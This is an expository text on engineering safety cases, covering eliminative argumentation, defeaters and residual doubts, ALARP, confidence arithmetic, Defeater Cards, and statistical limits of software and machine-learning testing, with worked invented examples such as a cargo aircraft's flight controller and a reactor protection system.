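Bloomfield and colleagues describe eliminative argumentation as an attempt to refute the claim "the system is unsafe". If the attempt succeeds, the system is not unsafe, which in classical logic means it is safe.

Refuting a doubt means showing that it is false. "Nobody has shown that the light is faulty" is a much weaker claim than "The light is not faulty", and a team that spends its time rebutting objections could easily confuse the two.

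It also has to cover every way of being unsafe. Let *B*, *S* and *W* stand for "the bulb is OK", "the switch is OK" and "the wiring is OK". The positive case says

$$B \land S \land W \Rightarrow \text{the light is OK}$$

where ∧ means "and". Someone building the negative case might write

$$\neg B \lor \neg S \lor \neg W \Rightarrow \text{the light is faulty}$$

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". This is true, since any one of the three faults is enough. But ruling out all three does not show that the light is OK, because a fuse may have blown. To get from "none of these faults" to "not faulty", the electrician needs the arrow to run the other way:

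$$\text{the light is faulty} \Rightarrow \neg B \lor \neg S \lor \neg W$$

This means that every faulty light has at least one of the three faults, so the list is complete. It is also logically equivalent to the positive case's formula. The negative case therefore needs the same side claim and the same evidence, so showing completeness takes just as much work.

The change from "and" to "or" is easy to get wrong. If someone keeps "and" in the negative case, the light counts as faulty only when the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all bad. Showing that the bulb is good would then refute the case, and a light with dangerous wiring would pass. Bloomfield and colleagues gave their software a separate "or" step so that developers have to choose it deliberately and assessors can see that they did.

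### Use on real systems

In 2020, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of the Vancouver consultancy Critical Systems Labs published a paper about their experience with eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as a report of successful use on real systems. This is evidence that working engineers can use the method, but not that it served them better than a positive case would have. The company develops Socrates, an editor that supports the notation, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

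In the original method, a claim could rest only on the removal of doubts, not on subclaims. Diemert and colleagues also allow subclaims because they help to break a complicated claim into parts that are easier to argue. Their safety cases therefore rely partly on positive argument.

The best-known example is the case for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (2023). The case has 509 nodes and took about three months to create. CERN experts helped to validate it. Anyone can read it, which is unusual because companies tend to keep their safety cases private. Most public examples illustrate a technique and use generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified".

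A case built entirely around doubts can still omit some. When the Toronto group generated new defeaters for this case and the cruise control case, the developers accepted about a quarter of them.

The CERN case has other limits as evidence for the method. Its developers worked from open documentation, so it can't show much about whether looking for doubts during design would have changed it. Most of them worked for Critical Systems Labs and had considerable experience, and a team new to the method would probably take longer. No second team built a positive case for the same system.

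BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company thinks the approach makes a safety case more honest, which it says may be unwelcome to anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified. But its earlier cases, which used Goal Structuring Notation and a probabilistic model, also satisfied the auditors, so certification doesn't show which approach is better.

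### Positive or negative?

Supporters of the negative form mostly cite confirmation bias as their reason, and Diemert and colleagues give the Nimrod safety case as an example of it. Viger adds that engineers naturally have doubts about what they design, so a method should acknowledge these doubts instead of trying to hide them.

Diemert and colleagues also complain that traditional notations such as Goal Structuring Notation do not encourage doubt and cannot express residual risk. The complaint about doubt has been weaker since 2021, when Goal Structuring Notation gained its extension for recording challenges.

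Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive case, which argues for something useful about the system. They expect the layers of review in a regulated process to remove errors and excessive optimism. They still want eliminative argument in places, partly because examining a system from a hostile point of view helps counter complacency. Eliminative argument is also unavoidable once someone attaches a defeater to a positive case, because the team then has to refute a negative claim. In their software, a team can build a wholly eliminative argument by attaching an exact defeater to the top claim and refuting it.

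Their confidence in review looks optimistic, given how carelessly reviewers signed off the Nimrod safety case. But a negative case does not remove the bias either. A team that has to eliminate 200 doubts before a deadline has a strong incentive to dismiss them too easily, and it can do so by marking them "Assumed OK".

A positive case is probably easier for a newcomer to learn from. For example, it can explain that the drone avoids running out of power by landing itself when the battery reaches 20%. A newcomer could read a dozen eliminated doubts about the battery without learning this. A case made only of eliminated doubts is more useful to a reviewer who already understands the drone and wants to know what could still go wrong. A positive case with defeaters can serve both readers if the team works as thoroughly on the defeaters as it would if they were the whole argument.

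## Which doubts may remain, and how the decision is recorded

A team will end up with some doubts that it can neither refute nor design away, whether it argues for safety directly or by removing doubts. An aircraft that can survive two faults might suffer a third, and an engineer who checks requirements by hand might miss one. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) explains how a team can decide which of these doubts may stay in its safety case.

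### From doubt to decision

The first five of the procedure's six steps follow Bloomfield and Rushby's advice. The sixth makes explicit something they leave to the assessor's final statement.

1. State the doubt and the part of the case it challenges.
2. Estimate how likely it is to lead to harm, and how bad the harm could be.
3. Classify the risk.
4. Reduce the risk where possible.
5. Justify accepting what is left.
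6. Name the person who accepts it.

Risk here means likelihood multiplied by consequence, and the team should assume the worst case for both. That is feasible for sensor failures, where there is data on past failures. It is much harder for static analysis, in which a program checks code without running it. The program raises alarms that it cannot resolve, and people dismiss the ones that look false. A wrongly dismissed alarm could point to a harmless error or a fatal bug, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest at least measuring how often reviewers make this mistake.

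In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 has no method for this risk assessment. They tried to assess the risk from a doubt about whether anyone would notice a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack within a day, but could not estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has thought of yet. They suggest arguing for resilience instead.

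Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | What the team may do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone is above the threshold for concern | Eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might not be | Count them and estimate the total |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in total | Accept them |
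| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold | Accept them |

Experts both set the threshold and judge the risks, so a team under pressure could get the class it wants by changing either. It is safer to fix the threshold before anyone estimates the risks.

A team may sometimes accept an unconvincing written justification for an argument step. But if it suspects that the step's subclaims do not establish the conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby require it to investigate, however unlikely the problem seems.

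One proposal for the final sign-off is a "sentencing statement", which the assessor writes in the first person. In it, the assessor judges that the system is safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to tell. The assessor then states whether they understand the system, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, have explored doubts, and know what evidence would disprove the case. The adviser who signed off the Nimrod safety case had not read the reports, so could not honestly have written such a statement.

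A sentencing statement covers the whole case, so the record also needs to name the person who accepted each accepted doubt. That person should have the authority to refuse, because someone without it, such as an engineer who can't delay a launch, can report a risk but can't really accept it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually call this keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which followed the death of a miner in a roadway collapse. The Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

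ALARP can be stricter than a threshold. In an invented example, a doubt about a machine's wiring carries a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone, and the company's threshold is 1 in 10,000. Under Assurance 2.0 the company could accept the doubt. Under ALARP it first has to look at what a better cable would cost. Over 20 years the cable would prevent 0.0002 deaths, which is worth £400 if the company values preventing a death at £2 million.

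The company has to fit the cable if it costs £300 and can refuse if it costs £100,000. At £1,000, the cost is two and a half times the benefit, which probably isn't grossly disproportionate, so the company should still pay.

In Britain, the justification for accepting a doubt must therefore include the measures the team rejected and what each would have cost. Further investigation counts as a measure. ALARP is hardest to apply when the doubt is about the risk estimate itself. If the true chance of a death might be 1 in 1,000 per year, the cable might be worth £40,000, so the team should also run the calculation with its most pessimistic figure.

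### The third fault

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example of a residual doubt is a system built to tolerate two faults, which might meet more than two. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. An uncrewed cargo aircraft has a flight controller with several redundant channels. Across all of them, faults occur on average once per 10,000 hours, and a mission lasts 10 hours. The average number of faults per mission is therefore *μ* = 0.001. If faults are independent, the chance of three or more in one mission is

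$$P(N \ge 3) \approx \frac{\mu^3}{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 1.7 in 10 billion. Most people would happily accept that.

But a single event, such as a lightning strike or a bug in software that every channel runs, could also disable all three channels together. If such a common cause occurs once in a million missions, it is about 6,000 times more likely than three independent faults, and the first calculation leaves out almost all of the real risk.

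It also points the team towards the wrong repairs. Tolerating a third fault would cut the risk from independent faults to about 4 in 100 trillion but reduce the total risk by less than 0.02%. Even if the parts were ten times less reliable, independent faults would cause only about a seventh of the total. The doubt to examine is therefore whether the faults are independent. Wording it as "one cause might produce three faults" gives the team specific things to check, such as the power supplies, the shared software and the maintenance rota, which the true but broader "more than two faults might occur" does not.

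Flight experience does not settle the matter. Suppose the fleet flies 2,000 missions a year and has gone five years without a triple fault. The chance of such a record is 99% if the common cause occurs once in a million missions, and still 37% if it occurs once in 10,000. It would take about 3 million missions without a triple fault, or 1,500 years for this fleet, to show with 95% confidence from flight experience alone that the rate is below one in a million. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the design, for example from showing that the channels share no power supply.

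The team could write "there will be no more than two faults" into the case as an assumption, with a small probability of being wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to attach a defeater to the argument step and mark it as a residual risk, because readers are more likely to notice it there.

### How small doubts add up

If a conclusion needs several claims to be true, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims:

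$$\text{doubt}(C) \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n$$

If a conclusion rests on five claims, each held with 98% confidence, the doubts can add up to 10%, so the team can be sure of only 90% confidence in the conclusion. If the claims are independent, that confidence is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%.

This "sum of doubts" rule gives an upper limit on the overall doubt however the claims are related, and the doubt reaches that limit when no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write that the rule assumes independent claims, which is incorrect, but they are right that it is demanding. For a fragment of an argument with seven components, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each one to reach 95% overall.

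The chance that a system will fail can be much smaller than the doubt about the claim that it has no critical faults. If that doubt is 10%, and a faulty system would fail on one use in 1,000, the chance of failure on the next use is 10% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Accepted risks add up in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) remark in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that "10 might be OK, but not 100" when alarms are dismissed after static analysis. Suppose each dismissed alarm has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a serious accident and the threshold is 1 in 1,000. Ten alarms come to 1 in 2,000, which is acceptable. A hundred come to 1 in 200, five times the threshold, even though the risk from each alarm is the same.

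The four classes do not fully prevent this. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt negligible if many doubts "of a similar kind" together stay below the threshold. A case could contain 30 different kinds, each totalling a tenth of the threshold. Every kind would pass as negligible, yet the total would be three times the threshold. A team could also get a significant doubt accepted by splitting it into ten minor ones and filing them under different headings.

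Someone therefore has to add up the whole list of residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby's own mathematics supports this by showing that the chance of the top claim being false is at most the combined probability of three groups of residual doubts: gaps in the argument steps, weaknesses in the evidence, and steps that may not apply to this system. The result holds only if the team has found all the residual doubts, and the total is only as accurate as the estimates in it.

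### The dispute over numbers

Engineers disagree about whether to express confidence as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a disaster in support of each view. Officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which supports using numbers. But before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

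They make only limited use of numbers themselves. They calculate confidence only after the team has dealt with every defeater and judged the argument logically sound. They then use the figures to compare arguments, find weak spots and decide how much work to put into a less critical system. They attach little importance to the values themselves, with good reason, since taking such figures literally could make every aircraft seem too unsafe to board. In their 2022 report, they imagine an argument in which every step has three subclaims and a side claim, and everything at the bottom has 99% confidence. Multiplying upwards gives 96% after one level, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four.

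Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, both of NASA, examined 12 published methods in 2017 and built examples that produced absurd results. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of these:

- One method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 85%. Cutting the second figure to 0.01% lowered the first only to 86.4%.
- Averaging 20 claims can give a high score even if one of them has almost no support.
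- Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%, with no new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 nobody would have accepted a claim at 0.01% as true, so the case would have failed before anyone calculated anything. They call the splitting example contrived, because each tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole.

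The first reply works for extreme cases but not for milder ones. Engineers might well accept a claim as true at 80% confidence. If the other 19 claims are at 99%, the average is about 98%, and nobody looking only at the average would notice the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby would weight each claim by its share of the risk. This helps if the weights are right, but choosing them requires another judgement.

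In December 2025 they published a set of formulas to replace the sum of doubts. The choice depends on how the claims are related. For five claims at 98%, the formulas give very different answers:

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Doubt about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and any dependence is possible | Add the doubts | At most 10% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 9.6% |
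| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average the confidences | 2% |
| They overlap completely | Take the strongest claim | 2% |
| Each answers the same concern in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | About 3 in a billion |

The largest figure is about 30 million times the smallest, so choosing the row matters far more than choosing between 98% and 97% for a claim. The last row relies on independence, as the calculation for the third fault did.

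When two methods support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the methods' independence as a side claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that side claim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. With 90% confidence in their independence, the result falls to 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that a second method adds little when the side claim is weak. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and favourable evidence should not reduce confidence. Their formula for overlapping claims would give 95% here, which seems more sensible.

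Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid numbers because, they argue, a probability does not show how well the person who assigned it understood the subject. Most of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. Their method treats a claim as true or false only if the evidence points one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and experts recognise the method behind it. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, and so is everything that depends on it.

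Hafver and colleagues apply the method to software that looks for cracks in photographs. The software matched human experts on the same images, but experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the top claim stays uncertain. A team can turn such a doubt into an assumption, but only if it can enforce the assumption, detect when it fails and respond, or reasonably require someone else to control it. That is a good test for any doubt a team wants to accept. Hafver and colleagues acknowledge that the method is otherwise untried on real cases.

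Numbers seem most useful for comparing risks within a case. The estimate of one in a million for a common cause may be badly wrong, but it would have to be 6,000 times too high before independent faults deserved equal attention. The team can therefore use even a poor estimate to decide where to look. It can't do that with a figure of "94% confidence" for the whole case.

### Defeater Cards

The Defeater Card that Gohar and colleagues proposed in 2026 is a one-page form for recording a defeater, the reasons behind the decision about it and any risk that remains. To design it, they collected 46 papers on safety cases and on related problems such as auditing AI systems. Two of them independently labelled the gaps and good practices in the papers, and the group turned the results into 16 criteria:

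| Theme | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Provenance (3 criteria) | How people found the defeater, what prompted the discovery, and the system version and project phase |
| Auditability (2) | The contributors' expertise, and a trail of what each contributed |
| Justification and scope (5) | The rationale, assumptions, severity and likelihood, operating context, and affected component |
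| Mitigation (4) | The measures and their limits, monitoring and re-evaluation triggers, residual risks, and how reliable the measures are |
| Dialectic reasoning (2) | The challenges and replies, and how the decision changed between reviews |

The card arranges these under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The rationale goes under "why" and the residual risk under "how". Re-evaluation triggers also belong under "how", but they have no line of their own, and people could easily leave them out. The "Event/Trigger" line under "when" is for the conditions that cause the problem, such as a sensor drifting, not for re-evaluation triggers.

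There is also no line for the person who accepts the risk. The "who" section is for the people and tools that examined the defeater, and Gohar and colleagues advise giving people's professional backgrounds instead of their names, for privacy. Leaving out names is reasonable for reviewers, but it doesn't work for acceptance, because someone has to answer for the decision later.

Gohar and colleagues filled in two cards as case studies. One covers the drone whose combined sensors sometimes react late to other aircraft. According to the card, this happens in glare or partial cloud, and the remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Not every airframe allows this, and some risk of missing an aircraft remains, so the drone also needs cautious alerts and a plan for descending quickly.

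According to the rationale on the same card, the cause is poor calibration, but limits on the camera's angle would not correct that. A reviewer can see this mismatch in a minute because both entries are on one page.

The other card is for a molecular program, a set of DNA strands that react in a designed sequence and could one day help deliver drugs. The claim in its safety argument is that the program reliably registers the order in which its inputs arrive. The defeater is that the program's timing shifts with the concentration of the inputs and the length of the short segments where strands first bind. The researchers adjusted both, and the timing then stayed within 5% of the prediction.

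The card is marked "Mitigated" but lists several remaining risks, including temperature, ageing chemicals and timing errors that build up when circuits are linked. Someone still has to accept these risks. A reviewer might also ask why the remedy allows segments of 5 to 7 units when the problem appeared consistently at 6 to 7.

Gohar and colleagues report that filling in the cards revealed assumptions that the original arguments had left unstated. They have published 12 more cards from seven systems. The form's designers filled in these examples, so it is not yet clear how well other engineers would use it.

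### A card for the third fault

All the details in the following card for the cargo aircraft are invented. It adds lines for rejected measures, re-evaluation triggers and acceptance to the published template.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | FC-07, version 1, accepted as a residual doubt |
| What: affected claim | The flight controller survives every credible combination of faults |
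| What: defeater | One cause could produce three or more faults in the same mission |
| Why: rationale | The argument covers up to two faults and treats them as independent |
| Why: assumptions | The channels have separate power supplies, and no technician services two channels on the same day |
| Why: severity and likelihood | Loss of the aircraft, about once in a million missions; independent faults add 1.7 in 10 billion |
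| Who: reviewers | A power engineer, a maintenance supervisor and an outside software specialist |
| When | Any mission, but most likely after maintenance or a software update |
| Where | All channels, on 10-hour cargo flights over sparsely populated land |
| How: mitigation | Separate supplies, staggered maintenance, and updates to one aircraft before the rest |
| How: limitations | All channels run the same operating system |
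| How: residual risk | At 2,000 missions a year, about a 1 in 500 chance of losing an aircraft each year |
| Measures rejected | A second operating system, because of its cost and the new faults it could introduce; estimate attached |
| Re-evaluation triggers | Two faults in one mission; a new supplier; a change of route; a change to the maintenance rota |
| Accepted by | Maria Lind, head of airworthiness, 2 March 2026; expires 1 March 2027 |

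The residual risk can be stated as 1 in 500 per year or as one in a million per mission. The person who signs should see both figures, because they describe the same risk but give very different impressions of it. A reviewer should probably look next at the shared operating system, where the argument for independence is weakest, and at the estimate behind the decision not to replace it.

### Reopening an accepted doubt

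When one of the triggers occurs, someone changes the card's status from accepted to open. The doubt then blocks the top claim again, and the operator must decide whether the aircraft can keep flying meanwhile, perhaps with restrictions. The team investigates, revises the estimate and asks for a new decision. It keeps the old version of the card, since the earlier reasons may help explain what went wrong. It should also look for other cards with the same assumption. For example, if a new supplier has put the same chip in every power supply, the change probably affects other cards besides FC-07.

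Triggers should include near misses. Suppose an aircraft has two faults on one flight and lands safely, as its designers intended. If the faults were independent, they should occur together only about once in 2 million missions, or once in 1,000 years for this fleet. One such flight in the first year is strong evidence that they are not independent. Recording the flight only as a success would miss this evidence, which is available before an aircraft has crashed.

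No list of triggers is complete. Gohar and colleagues note that methods for updating safety cases automatically depend on triggers specified in advance, so they miss changes that nobody foresaw. An expiry date addresses this by forcing a review even if nothing seems to have happened.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar idea for whole aircraft types. No manufacturer can gather enough evidence before certification to predict decades of safe flying. The regulator needs enough evidence to cover perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and safe operation in that period supports a prediction for the next. They use Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo's method for worst-case prediction. If confidence that an aircraft has no critical faults is above 90%, 1,000 flights without a critical failure can support a useful prediction for a total of up to about 10,000 flights.

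### Which defeater to investigate first

An incident can reopen several doubts at once, and a team may not have the people to investigate them all. Barrett and colleagues proposed an order in 2025. Defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument come first. Next come those that would force the widest changes if they proved true, because such changes can make work on other defeaters obsolete. The team ranks the rest by a score:

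$$\text{score} = \frac{w_P \times \text{probability} + w_I \times \text{impact}}{w_E \times \text{effort}}$$

Probability is the chance that the defeater is true, impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim, and effort is the work needed to resolve it. All three range from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights *w*.

They illustrate this with two doubts about taking an AI system offline after a new kind of cyberattack. One is that the attack might go unnoticed for weeks, and the other is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. The numbers are hypothetical, and all weights are 1:

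| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack goes unnoticed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers do not follow the procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would therefore start with detection. The impact values are so much smaller than the probabilities that they hardly affect the result. Without impact, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and recommend testing several sets of weights.

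The effort weight, *w*<sub>E</sub>, cannot change the order, however, because it divides every score by the same amount. The paper suggests that a team short of staff might raise this weight, but to make effort count for more, the team would have to change the formula, for example by squaring the effort.

The estimated probabilities may not distinguish the defeaters well. Barrett and colleagues estimated them for eight defeaters with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and then revise them in rounds, but used language models in place of human experts. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, with a spread of 4 to 7 percentage points between repeated runs, so most of the differences are too small to rely on.

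More seriously, the score leaves out how much harm a defeater could cause. A doubt that is easy to resolve, with a probability of 0.5, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of 0.1, scores 5.1. A hard one with the same probability, an impact of 0.3 and an effort of 0.9 scores 0.89, even if it could kill people. During development the order may not matter much, because the team has to resolve both before the system goes into use. Once the system is running, people are exposed to the second doubt for as long as the team works on the first. For reopened doubts, it would be safer to rank by possible harm first and use the score only to break ties.

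## Defeaters in safety cases for complex software

Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and the mistake has no effect until some input reaches it. Software does not wear out like a battery connector, which can work loose after 2,000 flights. A program that gets the same input in the same state does the same thing every time.

Engineers can look up how often thousands of identical connectors have failed. A new program has no such history, so the evidence about it is indirect. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. A proof may show that the code matches its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Tests and proofs also depend on tools, such as the compiler that turns source code into a running program. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, novelty, difficulty and complexity tend to make software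 less reliable, and engineers increasingly use software for completely new tasks, such as controlling aircraft that would be unstable without it.

Each of these assumptions can have a defeater. The effect is easiest to see in testing, where the mathematics is simple.

### A test with no failures

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when the temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. Each time it has to act is called a demand. Suppose a team claims that the system's software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The team simulates 4,603 demands, chosen at random to match those expected in service, and the software responds correctly every time.

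If the software fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001,

$$(1 - 0.001)^{4603} \approx 0.01$$

Software that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands would therefore pass this test only 1% of the time, and worse software would pass less often. In this sense, passing the test supports the claim at 99% confidence. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives rounded figures of 4,600 demands for 99% confidence and 3,000 for 95%.

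A claim ten times stronger needs ten times as many tests. If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, 4,603 of them take about a month. Testing a claim of 1 in a million would take 88 years.

The arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer has to look at what it assumes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss several of these assumptions: the tests resemble real use, someone can judge the results correctly, the test equipment is sound, and the future will be like the past. With invented details for the reactor, the defeaters might be:

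| Defeater | Effect on the 1 in 1,000 claim | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The check on the results misses half the failures | Weakens to 1 in 500 | Twice as many tests, or a better check |
| Slow leaks are 1% of the tests but 10% of real demands | Weakens to 1 in 100 | Tests with the right mix |
| The tests included no slow leaks | No figure is possible | Tests of slow leaks |
| The test rig restarts the computer before every demand | Unknown | Long runs and analysis of the code |
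| The specified shutdown temperature is too high | Unknown | Analysis of the reactor |
| A programmer changed the software after the tests | Void for the new version | New tests, or proof that the change cannot matter |

A test oracle, often another program, determines whether each response was correct. If it detects only half the failures, software that fails on 2 in 1,000 demands appears to fail on 1 in 1,000. A test run with no observed failures that would otherwise support a claim of 1 in 1,000 then supports only 1 in 500. Supporting the original claim requires doubling the number of tests to about 9,200. In general, the team divides its bound on the failure rate by the share of failures the oracle detects.

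This works only if the oracle has at least an even chance of detecting each kind of failure. An oracle that checks whether the shutdown signal arrived, but not how quickly, will never detect a late shutdown, so four million clean results would be no better than 4,603. A reviewer should ask where the figure of one half came from. The team might have planted known faults and counted how many the oracle detected, but that covers only the kinds of fault the team thought of.

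The second defeater concerns the mix of demands. If slow leaks made up 1% of the tests, the software met only about 46 of them. In the worst case it fails only on slow leaks, which are ten times as common in service as in the tests, so the bound becomes 1 in 100. If *r*ᵢ is the share of real demands of kind *i* and *t*ᵢ is its share of the tests, then

$$p_{\text{service}} \le p_{\text{test}} \times \max_i \frac{r_i}{t_i}$$

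If the tests included no slow leaks, the ratio is infinite and the formula gives no bound. The formula also requires the real shares, and plant records have the least data on rare events. The effects of the first two defeaters multiply, so together they weaken the claim to 1 in 50, even though the software passed every test.

The effect of the restart is harder to quantify. A real protection system may run for months, but a counter that overflows after six months cannot cause a failure on a test computer that restarts every ten minutes. Testing can also miss a wrong shutdown temperature in the specification, because software that follows the specification can pass every test.

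If a programmer changes the software afterwards, even to correct a misspelled warning, the 4,603 results are for a different program. This is an undercutting defeater, because the results are still correct but no longer support a claim about the software in use. No factor can adjust the bound for the change. The team can repeat the month of tests or argue separately that the change does not matter, for instance by showing that the shutdown code is identical and runs on its own processor.

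Teams are most tempted to overlook this when a test finds a fault. Suppose the software fails on demand 3,000, a programmer repairs it, and it handles the remaining 1,603 demands correctly. Strictly, the repaired version has passed only 1,603 tests, which supports a claim of about 1 failure in 350 demands.

### Checking the oracle, and checking proofs

In a December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby consider how the software and the oracle can share a source of error. Engineers derive both from the specification, so a mistake in it can make both wrong. The report models this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain facts depend on which others and is used to calculate how evidence about one changes the probabilities of the rest. In its example, the specification is 99% likely to be correct. The oracle is 95% likely to be correct if the specification is, but only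 2% likely if it isn't.

With these and some other invented probabilities, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time, and a system that fails its tests is still 59% likely to be correct. Testing is therefore rather weak evidence in either direction, mainly because the oracle is poor.

An oracle is hard to assess directly, so one suggestion is to assess whether the specification is testable and start the tests only if it is. The chance of passing an incorrect system then falls to 13%.

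The probabilities printed in the report give about 14% and 8%, not 33% and 13%. The higher figures follow if a bad oracle passes an incorrect system 86% of the time instead of the printed 30%, so someone probably entered a different number in the software. The conclusion still holds, because checking the specification substantially reduces the error in both cases. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities as "plucked from the air" and value the exercise for making people think about what depends on what.

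Proof avoids the problem of choosing test inputs, but it has defeaters of its own. Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, built an assurance case for the reactor shutdown system from HARDENS, a project that relied heavily on formal methods. He found doubts about these points:

- whether translating a model into code was as good as proving that the two matched
- the requirements for hand-written parts, such as the operator's display and the self-test
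- how the case dealt with requirements for independence
- whether the formal requirements matched the customer's original request.

Most of these doubts arise where the proof ends and the argument relies on something else. Bloomfield acknowledges that some may come from his own misunderstanding and others from the limited scope of the demonstration.

### Components that learn from data

A program that finds pedestrians in camera images cannot have a complete specification, because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like. Developers train it on labelled pictures instead. The arithmetic of testing still applies, but its assumptions are harder to meet because the real demands include every street in every kind of weather, and each round of training produces new software.

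Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. They wrote it with a surveillance drone and a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass in mind. They held two workshops in 2020 to find defeaters, attended by people from Dstl and the Ministry of Defence and by outside experts from the United States and Germany. The June workshop covered requirements, and the July workshop covered sensors and the devices that check them.

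The participants brainstormed reasons why the arguments might fail. The team then recorded which part of the argument each defeater affected and what might be done about it. These are some of the defeaters in the templates:

| Defeater | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Nobody can trace a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it | More tests, repeated after each change |
| The training data does not represent the real world | Add data, justify how the team collected it, and compare it with test results |
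| Trials miss critical situations | Recreate known incidents |
| The simulation is not realistic enough | Use several simulations and trial the difficult parts |
| The accuracy measures do not measure safety | Link them to the hazard analysis |
| Different accuracy measures are hard to compare and combine | Further research |
| The kinds of data the sensor needs change over time | Collect new data and reassess regularly |

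Many of the responses amount to more tests or another expert review. These are sensible, but listing a response in a table does not refute the defeater. Listing "further research" acknowledges that the defeater is still active. For some other problems, such as having no practicable way to control the learned component, the templates include the option of not deploying the system.

Every requirements defeater raised in the workshops had a place somewhere in the overall case, and Bloomfield and colleagues took this as some reassurance about the case's structure. This is weak evidence, because people who comment on an argument tend to stay within its structure. The report also leaves human factors largely to future work, although one workshop defeater was that a person reviewing the machine's decisions may simply follow them. The planned next step was to try the templates on a specific vehicle.

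Fixing a problem in a system can introduce a new defeater into its safety case. In one set of results, YOLOv3, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, found 87% of traffic lights. When the developers added satellite positioning and a map of the lights, the system found all of them. The safety case then depends on the map, so a new set of lights at a junction becomes a defeater if the map doesn't include it.

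Combining several sensors has a similar drawback. If five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. But if all five were trained on pictures that contained no wheelchairs, they may all miss the same wheelchair, and a majority vote would not correct the error.

Road trials give more direct evidence, but in 2021 they were far from sufficient. In one set of trials, human drivers took control 110 times in 1.4 million miles. From this, Bloomfield and colleagues claimed with 95% confidence that there would be at most 89 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 for ordinary cars in the United States. They seem to have counted every takeover as a possible crash, which is surely too pessimistic. A lower figure would need an argument about which takeovers prevented a crash, and that argument would have defeaters too.

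### When the system or its surroundings change

The templates divide the top claim into a claim that the system is safe at first and a claim that it will stay safe. The second covers changes to the vehicle, its supporting services, and the world around it. Other road users may behave differently once they know a vehicle has no driver, so putting the vehicle into service can itself make the earlier trials less representative.

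Updates raise the last defeater in the reactor example again. If developers retrain a vehicle's perception software every month, no version is in use long enough to build up much of a record. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that leaving a known critical flaw in place may be riskier than updating, so a team should assess both choices.

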